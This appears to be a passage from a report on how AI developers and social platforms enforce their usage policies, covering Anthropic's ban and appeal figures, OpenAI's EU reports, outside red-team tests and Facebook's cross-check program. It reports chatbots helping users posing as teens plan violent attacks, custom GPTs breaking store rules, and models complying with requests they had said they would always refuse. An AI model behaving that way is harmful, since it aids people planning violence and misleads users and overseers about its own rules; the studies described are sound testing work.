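Developers count bans by account, and one person can open many accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly wanted to train their own models on the answers, a technique known as distillation. If Anthropic banned 5,000 of these accounts, it would have added 5,000 to its total for the activity of three companies.

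The total also leaves out every penalty short of a ban, and the hub gives no separate count of warnings or suspensions. A company that began banning people it used to warn would report more bans even if its users' behavior had not changed, and readers could not see that warnings had fallen.

### Possible reasons for the jump in 2026

Anthropic doesn't explain the figure of 11.4 million bans where it publishes it, but growth must account for some of the increase. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) describes an analysis of card payments by about 28 million US consumers, which found that Claude's paying subscribers had more than doubled in 2026. If bans had only doubled, there would have been about 3 million. However, free accounts may have grown faster than paid ones, and the company's revenue certainly did, rising more than eightfold from $1.4 billion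 in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, since the same customers can use more, but its rise makes growth a more plausible explanation than the subscriber figures alone would.

Even so, growth would not explain the rise in the overturn rate. If Anthropic had applied the same rules with the same accuracy to eight times as many people, bans, appeals and reversals should each have risen about eightfold. Bans and appeals did, but reversals rose 25-fold. The kinds of users Anthropic banned, the accuracy of its bans or its handling of appeals must therefore have changed too.

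Regional enforcement is one possible explanation. In July 2026, after a report that Chinese firms were getting round its restrictions, Anthropic told the press that it uses "continuous, evolving detection systems" to find and ban accounts that break its regional policy, according to Free Press Journal. Such bans could be numerous, and some would be easy to reverse. A traveller whose connection passes through an unsupported country may be able to prove where she lives more easily than a novelist who wrote threats can persuade a reviewer of what she meant. A shift towards regional bans could raise both the total number of bans and the overturn rate, but this is a guess, because Anthropic has not said how many of its bans were regional.

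Fake accounts are another possible explanation, but the known campaigns are too small. Besides the three developers in Bloomberg Law's story, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using thousands of fake accounts. Even 100,000 such accounts would make up less than 1% of the bans. Spammers and resellers might have run many more, but few of them would probably appeal, and the appeal rate held steady at about 3.5%. If nobody had wanted 10 million of the banned accounts back, 28% of the remaining 1.4 million would have had to appeal, eight times the usual share. Fake-account operators may also appeal, though, perhaps automatically.

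Better detection could also have raised the total, but Anthropic's child-safety figures, which it does break down, show why one shouldn't assume so. The company reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in early 2025, when it described only hash-matching, and 5,005 in late 2025, when it also mentioned classifiers. The classifiers may not explain most of that rise, since hash-matching still produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports in early 2026, while the classifier for previously unknown images produced only 2,018. Another 193 reports were for offences such as grooming, and 254 have no category. Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so the 2026 figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. A similar breakdown of bans would rule out several of the explanations above.

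### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Ban totals don't measure missed violations, but Anthropic disclosed a related figure to investors in October 2026, during its share offering. It estimated that customers whose use violated its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers revenue from before Anthropic restricted or closed the accounts. Revenue for those nine months was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

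Some delay is unavoidable, since a customer has to break a rule before anyone can detect it, and Anthropic calls the gap common across the industry. But judging by the sums, a good deal of rule-breaking seems to have gone on for some time before the company stopped it. The filing does not include the customers' names or how long each one kept its access. An aggregate share of revenue would not reveal uneven treatment, such as one firm losing access after a day and another after six months for the same conduct.

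The 5% to 7% covers only the customers Anthropic eventually identified as violators, so payments from violators it never found are in the other 93% to 95%. Anthropic warned that the number could change as it uncovers more activity, and that some customers return through replacement accounts. The estimate could also be too high if Anthropic wrongly identified some customers as violators. Sceptics say developers have a financial incentive not to enforce their policies, and the estimate gives an indication of its size, because a company that closes such accounts gives up large sums. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

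The company also said that in August and September 2026 it had expanded its systems for spotting and restricting violators. The expansion came too late to explain the 11.4 million bans, a count that ends in June, but it could make the total rise again in the second half of 2026 even if people don't change how they use Claude.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives no worldwide total of bans, appeals or reversals, so nobody can repeat the calculations above for ChatGPT. The page gives figures on child safety and governments' requests for data, and links to OpenAI's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

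In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. ChatGPT has many more users, and the two companies' products handle images differently, so the ratio doesn't measure how strict each company is or how dangerous its users are. OpenAI bans an account when its team finds child sexual abuse material, so the reports imply many bans, though one account can lead to several reports.

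OpenAI's figures on government requests have little to do with its own rules. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for account details such as names and payment records, and disclosed data in response to 146. It also disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content such as chats, and one of 10 emergency requests. In the next six months, it received 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. These figures exclude the referrals OpenAI makes to police on its own initiative.

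OpenAI's closest equivalent to a ban count is its DSA report, which covers only the EU. The company publishes the numbers as spreadsheets in the European Commission's required format and explains them in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The report covers ChatGPT, its search feature, the store of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora.

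According to the letter, OpenAI lists warnings as suspensions in its spreadsheets because it doesn't use a separate heading for warnings. If it warned 10,000 users and suspended 500, the spreadsheet would show 10,500 suspensions, and a reader could conclude that OpenAI had locked out 21 times as many people as it did. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so removing a custom chatbot and closing its maker's account counts as two actions, even for a single violation.

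The reported handling times also need careful reading. For a broad category, such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then reports the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received. Suppose OpenAI handled 10,000 reports in one subcategory within an hour and a single report in each of two others after 100 hours. The published median for the whole category would be 100 hours, even though OpenAI handled nearly all the reports within an hour.

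Figures on user reports have a different problem. OpenAI lists each report under the violation the user alleged, even if its reviewers found a different one, and closes the report without action if they found none. A count of reports that led to no action therefore wouldn't separate complaints a reviewer dismissed from those nobody answered. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group CCDH, says that only one report got a response when the group tested the EU reporting form in September 2025.

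### Comparing the companies

*Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, from Creatives Unite, explains that the DSA requires services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU to report twice a year and smaller ones once a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not as easy to compare, although the European Commission says the common format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Anthropic's report covers May to December 2025, while OpenAI's covers the whole year. Anthropic includes only the Claude.ai features that it considers subject to the law, while OpenAI includes all of ChatGPT. Anthropic also counts web addresses that its search provider blocked at its direction, which is moderation under the law but doesn't penalize any user.

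Comparing OpenAI's own figures from different years is only slightly more reliable. Its first DSA report covered 17 February to 31 December 2024, which is 46 fewer days than in 2025. OpenAI warns that changes to its products, policies or methods can also affect the figures.

The published user numbers are unsuitable for calculating enforcement actions per user, which could help correct for size. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives EU user figures for ChatGPT search, but the enforcement data also cover several other services. Anthropic discloses only that its EU users fall "well below" 45 million.

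| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide bans | Every half-year since late 2024 | No total on its transparency page |
| Worldwide appeals and reversals | Every half-year since late 2024 | No total on its transparency page |
| Bans by rule broken | Not in the worldwide figures | No worldwide figures |
| Child-abuse reports, early 2026 | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Government requests for data | Half-yearly reports | Half-yearly reports; 794 requests in early 2026 |
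| EU report for 2025 | Some Claude.ai features, May–December | ChatGPT and four other services, January–December |

Other developers appear to publish less about their chatbots. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube in the first half of 2025, but does not list the Gemini chatbot. Meta reports under the same law on Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft on Bing and LinkedIn, and X on its social network. Those reports mostly concern posts, adverts and search results, and the number of accounts Instagram closes does not show how Meta polices its AI assistant. There seem to be no public figures over time on bans, appeals and reversals for Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot or xAI's Grok, or for the chatbots of the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

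Anthropic's 11.4 million bans therefore have no benchmark. They might reflect unusually strict enforcement, an unusual number of fake or foreign accounts, or a rate that is normal for the industry but that other companies don't publish. A developer that publishes nothing may well make more mistakes than Anthropic, but critics have only Anthropic's 42,000 reversals to work from.

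## Outside tests of enforcement, and exceptions for some customers

Developers' own figures show little about the violations they miss, so researchers, journalists and campaigners have tested for them. They usually make requests that a policy forbids and record what happens. These tests can find three kinds of failure: the model answers a request it should have refused, the company takes no action against the account, or a banned product stays listed in the company's store. Anyone can check a model's answers in an afternoon, but finding out what happens to the account takes longer, and most testers don't do it.

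### Banned chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI's GPT Store is a public catalogue of custom chatbots, called GPTs, which users build by writing instructions for one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI uses software and people to review each GPT before publication, but according to *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, the news site TechCrunch found many GPTs that appeared to break the store's rules. These examples can't show how common such GPTs are, because a reporter could find some in any large store.

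Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 GPTs in the same way. They chose them from the results of store searches for words linked to three of OpenAI's rules, such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". For each GPT, OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote five direct requests to break the relevant rule and judged the replies. A GPT failed if it gave even one bad reply. GPT-4o's verdicts matched a person's on 39 of the 40 replies the researchers checked.

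In all, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The search terms picked out likely offenders, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole store. The failure rate also varied widely by rule. It was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those related to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's rule on romance banned a kind of product, GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so a GPT advertised as a girlfriend broke the rule by being in the store, whatever it wrote in a chat. The rule against academic dishonesty covered conduct, and GPTs that broke it did so mostly because of the underlying model. One popular GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. The team also put its requests to plain GPT-4 and reached the same verdict for 93% of the 688 GPTs it could compare. Removing the document-searching GPT from the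 store would therefore have achieved little, because a student could probably have got the essay from ChatGPT.

The 98% may include GPTs that were not built for a banned purpose. The search terms included "relationship" and "sex", which would also turn up GPTs that advise couples. The researchers treated romantic role-play as a violation, so a GPT built to give advice could fail if it role-played when a tester asked it to.

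The team then emailed its evidence to OpenAI. Five days later OpenAI expressed interest and pointed to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which the researchers considered unworkable for so many. After two weeks, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone from the store, or 1.5% if they reported all 459. This is stronger evidence of poor enforcement than the original listings, because OpenAI had the team's evidence by then. It also suggests uneven treatment, since the seven included simulated romantic partners and many similar GPTs apparently stayed up. However, OpenAI may have removed more later, and it may have read the rules more narrowly than the researchers did. Cost is a weak excuse, because the whole evaluation used $10.06 worth of GPT-4o, just over a cent per GPT.

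Rodriguez and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how popular GPTs were and how often they complied. This is only mildly reassuring about favouritism, because the researchers compared how the GPTs behaved, not what OpenAI did about them.

Some violations are visible without any conversation. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, the add-ons that connect GPTs to outside services. Several Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. Several out of thousands is a low rate, but a ban on collecting passwords is among the easiest rules to check.

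### Tests of what the models will answer

In late 2025, the campaign group CCDH and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. In each, the user gave signs of planning violence, such as a school shooting or a synagogue bombing. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity's chatbot helped every time, and Meta AI helped 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

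Meta told CNN that it had made a fix but did not describe it, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, according to *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and to the fictional nature of its characters. The reported changes mean the published rates may be out of date for several of the ten chatbots. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* judged the study limited in scope and statistical rigor. A rate from 18 scripted scenarios can't be applied to real users in general.

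Perplexity's 100% is the best score in the test for consistency alone, since its chatbot treated every would-be attacker the same way. But that treatment plainly conflicted with the company's rules. All 30 policies Klyman examined, including Perplexity's, prohibited generating content that breaks the law.

These rates measure only how the models answered. If a company had flagged the chats and suspended the account the next day, its score would have been the same. A company whose model always refused would also score well, even if it did nothing about a user who made the same request every night. CCDH could measure account enforcement by keeping its test accounts open for another month and recording every warning and suspension. Its test of OpenAI's EU reporting form, in which one report in twenty got a response, came closer to measuring what the company does. Otherwise, failures in account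 enforcement tend to become public after a tragedy. Before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the shooter, but she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

An earlier CCDH study of ChatGPT and teenagers also examined only the chatbot's answers. The group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to Value the Markets' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens*. OpenAI replied that it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations, but did not address the findings directly.

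In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to compare developers more systematically, using the documents in which the companies describe how their models should behave. They split these documents into 46 statements for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 23 for Google, tested each statement with 20 prompts, and had each developer's own model judge the replies. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse than its average on avoiding political manipulation, a subject close to the ban on campaigning in OpenAI's 2024 usage policy.

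The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Google's 23 statements came from the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, not from a policy for Gemini. The team also chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad replies, so the percentages don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. And the judges sometimes applied the statements far too literally. They marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's document called for a disclaimer and generic advice in an emergency.

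Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found a much wider gap. GPT-4o, by now an old model, failed 70.7% of the firm rules that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of the firm rules in Anthropic's equivalent. Rhodes and Singer tested each rule with four prompts, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure, and used a Claude model as the judge. To check for bias, they had models from two other companies score the same replies. The tested models' ranking did not change, but a model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good part of the gap may also come from the documents, since one company's rules can be harder to follow than another's. After adjusting for that, they could not show that models follow their own developer's document any better than other models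 do.

Both studies concern model behaviour policies, not usage policies. For example, *SpecEval* includes a rule that refusals should be short and not preachy, which Claude often broke, but that rule applies to the model and not to its users. The studies provide evidence about refusals but not about later steps of enforcement, such as closing a user's account.

It can also be hard to decide which rule a request falls under. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models to state their own safety rules and then tested whether they followed them. In 82% of the violations it found, a model had said it would always refuse a kind of request and then complied with one. For example, GPT-4.1 had said it would refuse every request for burglary instructions, but it gave advice to someone who wanted to take over a piece of a neighbour's yard. The paper counted this as a violation, but a reasonable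 person might call it a boundary dispute, in which case the model didn't break its stated rule.

All these tests compare models, but consistent enforcement is mostly about how a company treats its users. A better test would send identical requests from accounts that differed only in language, age or subscription price, and track what happened to each account as well as how the model answered.

### Researchers who lose their accounts

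Anyone who runs such a test breaks the rules, or at least appears to. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check them. They also described OpenAI's enforcement against such research as often lax. A researcher could therefore work undisturbed for months and then lose an account for something other researchers were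 still doing.

Most of these accounts had broken the rules as written, so the bans were not, strictly speaking, wrongful. A developer that banned every tester would be enforcing its rules consistently. Longpre and colleagues want developers to change the rules by making two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue people for good-faith research. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any it had penalised by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and usually keep dangerous details confidential for up to 90 days.

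One objection to the proposal is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Protection would therefore depend on conduct, and someone who never reported a flaw, or who broke the law, would get none. But the developer would still have to tell researchers from criminals when a classifier flags an account, before there is any report to examine. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and answer for their behaviour, or that the developer could run an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes. They insist that the company should not have sole discretion over who counts as acting in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time.

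Outside approval would also make access fairer. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might hear nothing back. This evidence is weak because it comes from informal conversations among people who do such work, but a usage policy should not produce the unequal treatment they described.

Developers have adopted parts of this. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor, which had covered traditional security research, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the scope remained unclear. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of seven companies. Anthropic was not one of the three, but it now takes appeals and publishes how many it grants. Anthropic has also said that its new rule against abusing Claude does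 not cover model testing, but this exemption applies only to that rule.

Progress elsewhere looks slow. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, and third-party reporting was among the weakest areas. In November 2026 Rhodes and Singer still left out 88 of the 489 rules they could otherwise have tested, because testing them would have meant asking for content that usage policies prohibit. Nearly all 88 were in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents. Rhodes and Singer expect models to obey these rules more reliably than the rest. That may well be true, but outside tests are supposed to check such beliefs.

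### Published exceptions and private ones

A safe harbor would be a published exception, which changes the rule for a publicly defined group of people. Unequal application means keeping the rule but letting some people break it, as Facebook did with prominent users. A company can publish many exceptions and still enforce its policy consistently, as long as everyone who qualifies gets them.

Private contracts are harder to classify because outsiders know that OpenAI and Anthropic can relax rules for selected customers, but usually not which customers have exceptions or what those exceptions permit. Klyman makes the same point about models whose public licence doesn't restrict use, since a commercial customer may have agreed to restrictions in a private contract. If a journalist discovers a weapons manufacturer using a model whose policy prohibits weapons development, the developer may have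 missed a violation, ignored it, or signed a contract that allows this use, and outsiders can't tell which.

The written rules also vary. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares five developers and lists restrictions on surveillance and law-enforcement uses for Anthropic and OpenAI, but none for Google, xAI or DeepSeek. OpenAI has also changed its rules for military customers in general. In January 2024 it reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses so that it could work with armed forces. Consistency requires a developer to change its published rule before it changes its practice, so this change would be consistent even if critics dislike it.

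### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

The best-documented argument over a customer's terms is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products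 within 180 days.

Anthropic won one court challenge and lost another. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but barred it from telling other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate challenge, brought under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a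 national security risk.

The dispute shows that Anthropic would give up a large customer to keep two of its usage rules, which counts against the idea that developers drop any restriction a powerful client dislikes. But the two sides were arguing over what the contract would permit, not over a breach of it, so the dispute isn't evidence about enforcement. Anthropic had already relaxed other terms for national security customers. A government analyst could therefore do some things with Claude that would get an ordinary user banned. As long as the contract allows this, Anthropic is applying different rules to different customers rather than failing to enforce a rule.

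The term Hegseth wanted would have gone further than an exception, because a developer that lets a customer do anything lawful has no policy of its own left to enforce against that customer. His instruction covered the department's AI contracts in general, so other developers faced the same demand. Any that accept it will have one policy for the public and almost none for the military. Outsiders may also hear less about such terms in future. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals court's broad reading of the law could make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the department.

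### Resellers and competitors

Many businesses get their models through a cloud company, which has its own usage policy and may sell models from several developers. In 2024 Amazon Web Services offered models from seven, including Amazon. Klyman compared the developers' policies across the 127 prohibited uses and found that Anthropic's agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of them. Amazon would have had to run several quite different systems to enforce every developer's rules, and Klyman saw little evidence that cloud companies were doing so. A firm that uses Claude through a reseller may therefore face looser enforcement than one that buys it from Anthropic, even if nobody decided to favour it. However, large firms have lawyers who worry about breaking contracts, so they may follow the rules whether or not anyone is checking.

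Developers also restrict their competitors. In Klyman's sample, six policies prohibited using a model's outputs to train other models, and another 16 prohibited building a competing service. These rules protect the developer's business, so it has a reason to enforce them that it lacks for a rule against plagiarism. Anthropic's accusations against rival laboratories included a count of their exchanges with Claude, which suggests that it investigates such cases closely. Its ban totals don't show whether it puts as much effort into enforcing rules that protect other people.

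### Models that anyone can download

The enforcement described above depends on the developer being able to see what people do with its model and cut them off, which it can't do when the model is downloadable. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and users copy them to their own computers. The developer then has no chats to scan with a classifier and no accounts to suspend. Training the model to refuse certain requests helps only until somebody retrains it. If another company hosts the model for the public, that company can see the chats, but it may have different rules or none.

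The developer could in theory sue, since usage policies for these models are usually part of a copyright licence. However, Klyman says it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. Even if it does, legal scholars argue that people who download a model have no duty to enforce its restrictions on those they pass it to, and that the developer can't sue those later users. More than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carried the licence of Meta's Llama 2, so someone who violates it might have received the model through several other people rather than from Meta.

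Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman studied published model weights with restrictions attached. Their policies listed more prohibited uses on average than those of developers who kept their models private, 24.5 against 20. One reason Klyman offers is that a prohibition has little downside for a developer that can't enforce it. The rules still have some effect, because a cautious company will obey a licence and most individuals have no wish to break it. Researchers like downloadable models because no developer can suspend them for testing one. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the research on flaws in AI models used Meta's Llama for this reason, so some of the best-studied models have usage policies that their developer can hardly enforce.

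## Whether publicity drove enforcement at social platforms

Most of the evidence on whether publicity changes enforcement is about Facebook. The most useful evidence compares how the company handled the same posts before and after a journalist asked about them. Case histories in which Facebook changed a rule soon after a scandal are weaker evidence, because the company might have changed the rule anyway.

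### Forty-nine disputed decisions

In 2017 the newsroom ProPublica asked readers how Facebook was applying its hate-speech rules, and they sent in more than 900 posts. Reporters picked 49 and asked Facebook to explain each decision. Facebook said its reviewers had made a mistake in 22 cases and defended their decisions in 19. In six more, the content broke the rules but no reviewer had properly judged it, for example because nobody had reported it correctly. Facebook said it lacked the information to respond on the last two.

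All 49 came from people who thought Facebook had got it wrong, so 22 in 49 is not an error rate. The test is better evidence of what a reporter's question could achieve. In four of the 22 mistakes, Facebook had deleted something its rules allowed. In the other 18 it had left up content that broke them, and it removed most of this after ProPublica asked. Neither the posts nor the rules had changed in the meantime, and users had often complained already. At least a dozen people had complained about a page called Jewish Ritual Murder, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had protested about it in 2012. Facebook took the page down after ProPublica's inquiry. This case meets the hardest condition for calling enforcement reactive, because Facebook had the relevant facts years before it acted.

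However, the inquiry also got each post a second, more careful review, which might have ended the same way if an ordinary user had asked for it. Nobody can check this, because Facebook had no formal appeals process at the time. Of the hundreds of readers who wrote in, only the Grammy-winning musician Janis Ian said that feedback had changed a decision, and some of her fans had contacted people they knew in Silicon Valley. Facebook also did not give way every time a reporter asked. It defended 19 of the 41 decisions that its reviewers had actually made and that it could assess.

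Facebook's public account of the test was less exact. In *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, its vice president Justin Osofsky wrote that 28 items broke the rules and that the company stood by its decision to keep the other 19 up. But ProPublica's item-by-item list shows that the 28 include the four that Facebook had wrongly deleted, and that Facebook had taken down five of the 19.

The investigation also found inconsistent decisions unrelated to press attention. Reviewers removed a one-line comment calling for death to Muslims after users repeatedly reported it, but approved an image with much the same message. Facebook corrected the second decision after ProPublica asked about it, but the correction did not explain why the two decisions had differed. An earlier ProPublica story, from June 2017, had a wider effect. It revealed that Facebook's secret guidelines protected "white men" from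 hate speech but not "black children", because age was not a protected category. Facebook responded by adding age to the protected categories, which changed the rule for all users.

### A photograph and a livestream

The dispute over Nick Ut's 1972 Vietnam War photograph is the best-documented case of publicity overturning a rule. The picture shows nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked from a napalm attack. Facebook normally presumed that an image of a naked child broke its standards, according to The Local's *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo* (2016). Toh (2016) reports in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies* that two former employees told Reuters that trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove.

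In August 2016 Facebook deleted the picture from a Norwegian author's page. The argument grew, and on 9 September Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the photograph herself. By then, Facebook had removed many copies and suspended some of the accounts that posted them, according to Fortune (2016). On 9 September Facebook also announced that it would restore the picture because of its historical importance.

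Osofsky called the removal a "mistake", but the reviewers had done what their trainers taught them. Given that training, Facebook learned nothing new about the photograph from the Norwegian protest, only how people would react to its removal. Reuters reported that at least five senior executives regularly directed content decisions, particularly in high-profile controversies, which may explain how the outcome could change so fast. A post that made the news could therefore be judged by different people from one that didn't.

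In October 2016, Kaplan and Osofsky announced in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* that Facebook would begin allowing more newsworthy items even if they broke its standards. Meta has confirmed the link between coverage and change, which in most such sequences is a guess from the timing. Its *Our approach to newsworthy content* says it introduced the allowance "after receiving global criticism" over the photograph. The allowance has lasted, and Meta documented 44 newsworthy decisions in the year to June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. Six of the 44 could apply more broadly, for example to a phrase, but the allowance is still a tiny exception to the ordinary rules, much as Ananny and Gillespie's account of shocks and exceptions would predict.

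Facebook's response to the Christchurch massacre is harder to interpret. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand while livestreaming on Facebook. Until then, Facebook had generally removed a first offender's post and blocked the person only for repeated violations, according to the National Observer. On 14 May, 60 days after the attack, it announced a "one-strike" rule under which anyone who broke its most serious policies even once would lose access to Facebook Live for a set period, such as 30 days.

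Facebook announced its new livestream rules a day before world leaders were due to meet in Paris to launch the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments against online extremism. The campaign group Counter Extremism Project, in *Facebook’s Belated Response to Christchurch Massacre Mirrors Previous Reactive Policy Changes*, noted the timing and called the announcement a cynical attempt to win good headlines and forestall regulation. The date does suggest official pressure, but the massacre itself was a reason to tighten the rules, with or without publicity. Facebook had also learned of a weakness in its systems, which its officials admitted had failed to prevent the broadcast, as Youn (2019) reports in *After New Zealand mosque attacks, Facebook changes its livestream policy*.

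The new rule would have stopped the gunman only if Facebook had already caught him breaking a serious rule. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strictly the company kept applying it, because a month's ban from livestreaming leaves little public trace. The napalm photograph is therefore better evidence that publicity mattered, though far less was at stake.

### Extra review for prominent users

Meanwhile, Facebook's ordinary procedures took the risk of bad publicity into account. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, that described a program called cross-check, which gave posts by selected users extra review before Facebook would remove them. The Journal reported that the program covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

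The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes how cross-check worked. Facebook normally removed an ordinary user's post once software or a reviewer decided that it broke the rules, but it left a listed user's post up while a regional team examined it. If that team also found a violation, the post went to a specialist team, which could remove it or pass it to policy, legal and communications staff, and sometimes on to senior leaders. A post could go through five reviews, including the first decision. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

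This favoured listed users even if every reviewer was impartial. Suppose each reviewer independently recognises a real violation 90% of the time. An ordinary user's violating post then comes down 90% of the time, but a listed user's post has to fail at least three reviews, so it comes down at most 73% of the time.

Delay was a further advantage because, by Meta's own account, people mostly view posts when they are new. Reviews took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States, and one post waited 222 days. When the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without consent, they drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed them more than a day later, a delay it blamed on a backlog.

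Meta described cross-check as a way to prevent wrongful removals, and it did prevent many. Reviewers found that between 30% and 90% of the listed users' flagged posts, depending on the period, broke no rule. But ordinary users suffered wrongful removals too, and Meta chose whom to protect partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. The Board concluded that a key aim was to avoid provoking people who could reach those executives or create a public controversy. The risk of publicity could therefore influence a decision without any press coverage, and it made enforcement looser for the people most able to attract attention.

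Facebook knew about the unequal treatment well before the public did. In a confidential 2019 review quoted in The Verge Today (2022), internal reviewers called the widespread favouritism "not publicly defensible" and admitted that the company was not following the practice it described to its users. Facebook may have made some repairs over the next two years, but the larger changes followed the leak. On 28 September 2021, within weeks of the Journal's story, the company asked the Board for advice, as Facebook's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) records. It also extended secondary review to posts by any user, using software to select the posts. The Board believed this was partly a response to the criticism.

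Ordinary users got a weaker version, in which their posts were reviewed only if capacity remained after the guaranteed reviews for listed users. If no reviewer reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, it left the queue and Facebook applied the original penalty. In spring 2022, reviewers found that about 70% of the posts they reached in this queue broke no rule. If the posts they didn't reach were similar, Facebook penalized many people for posts it had reason to suspect broke no rule.

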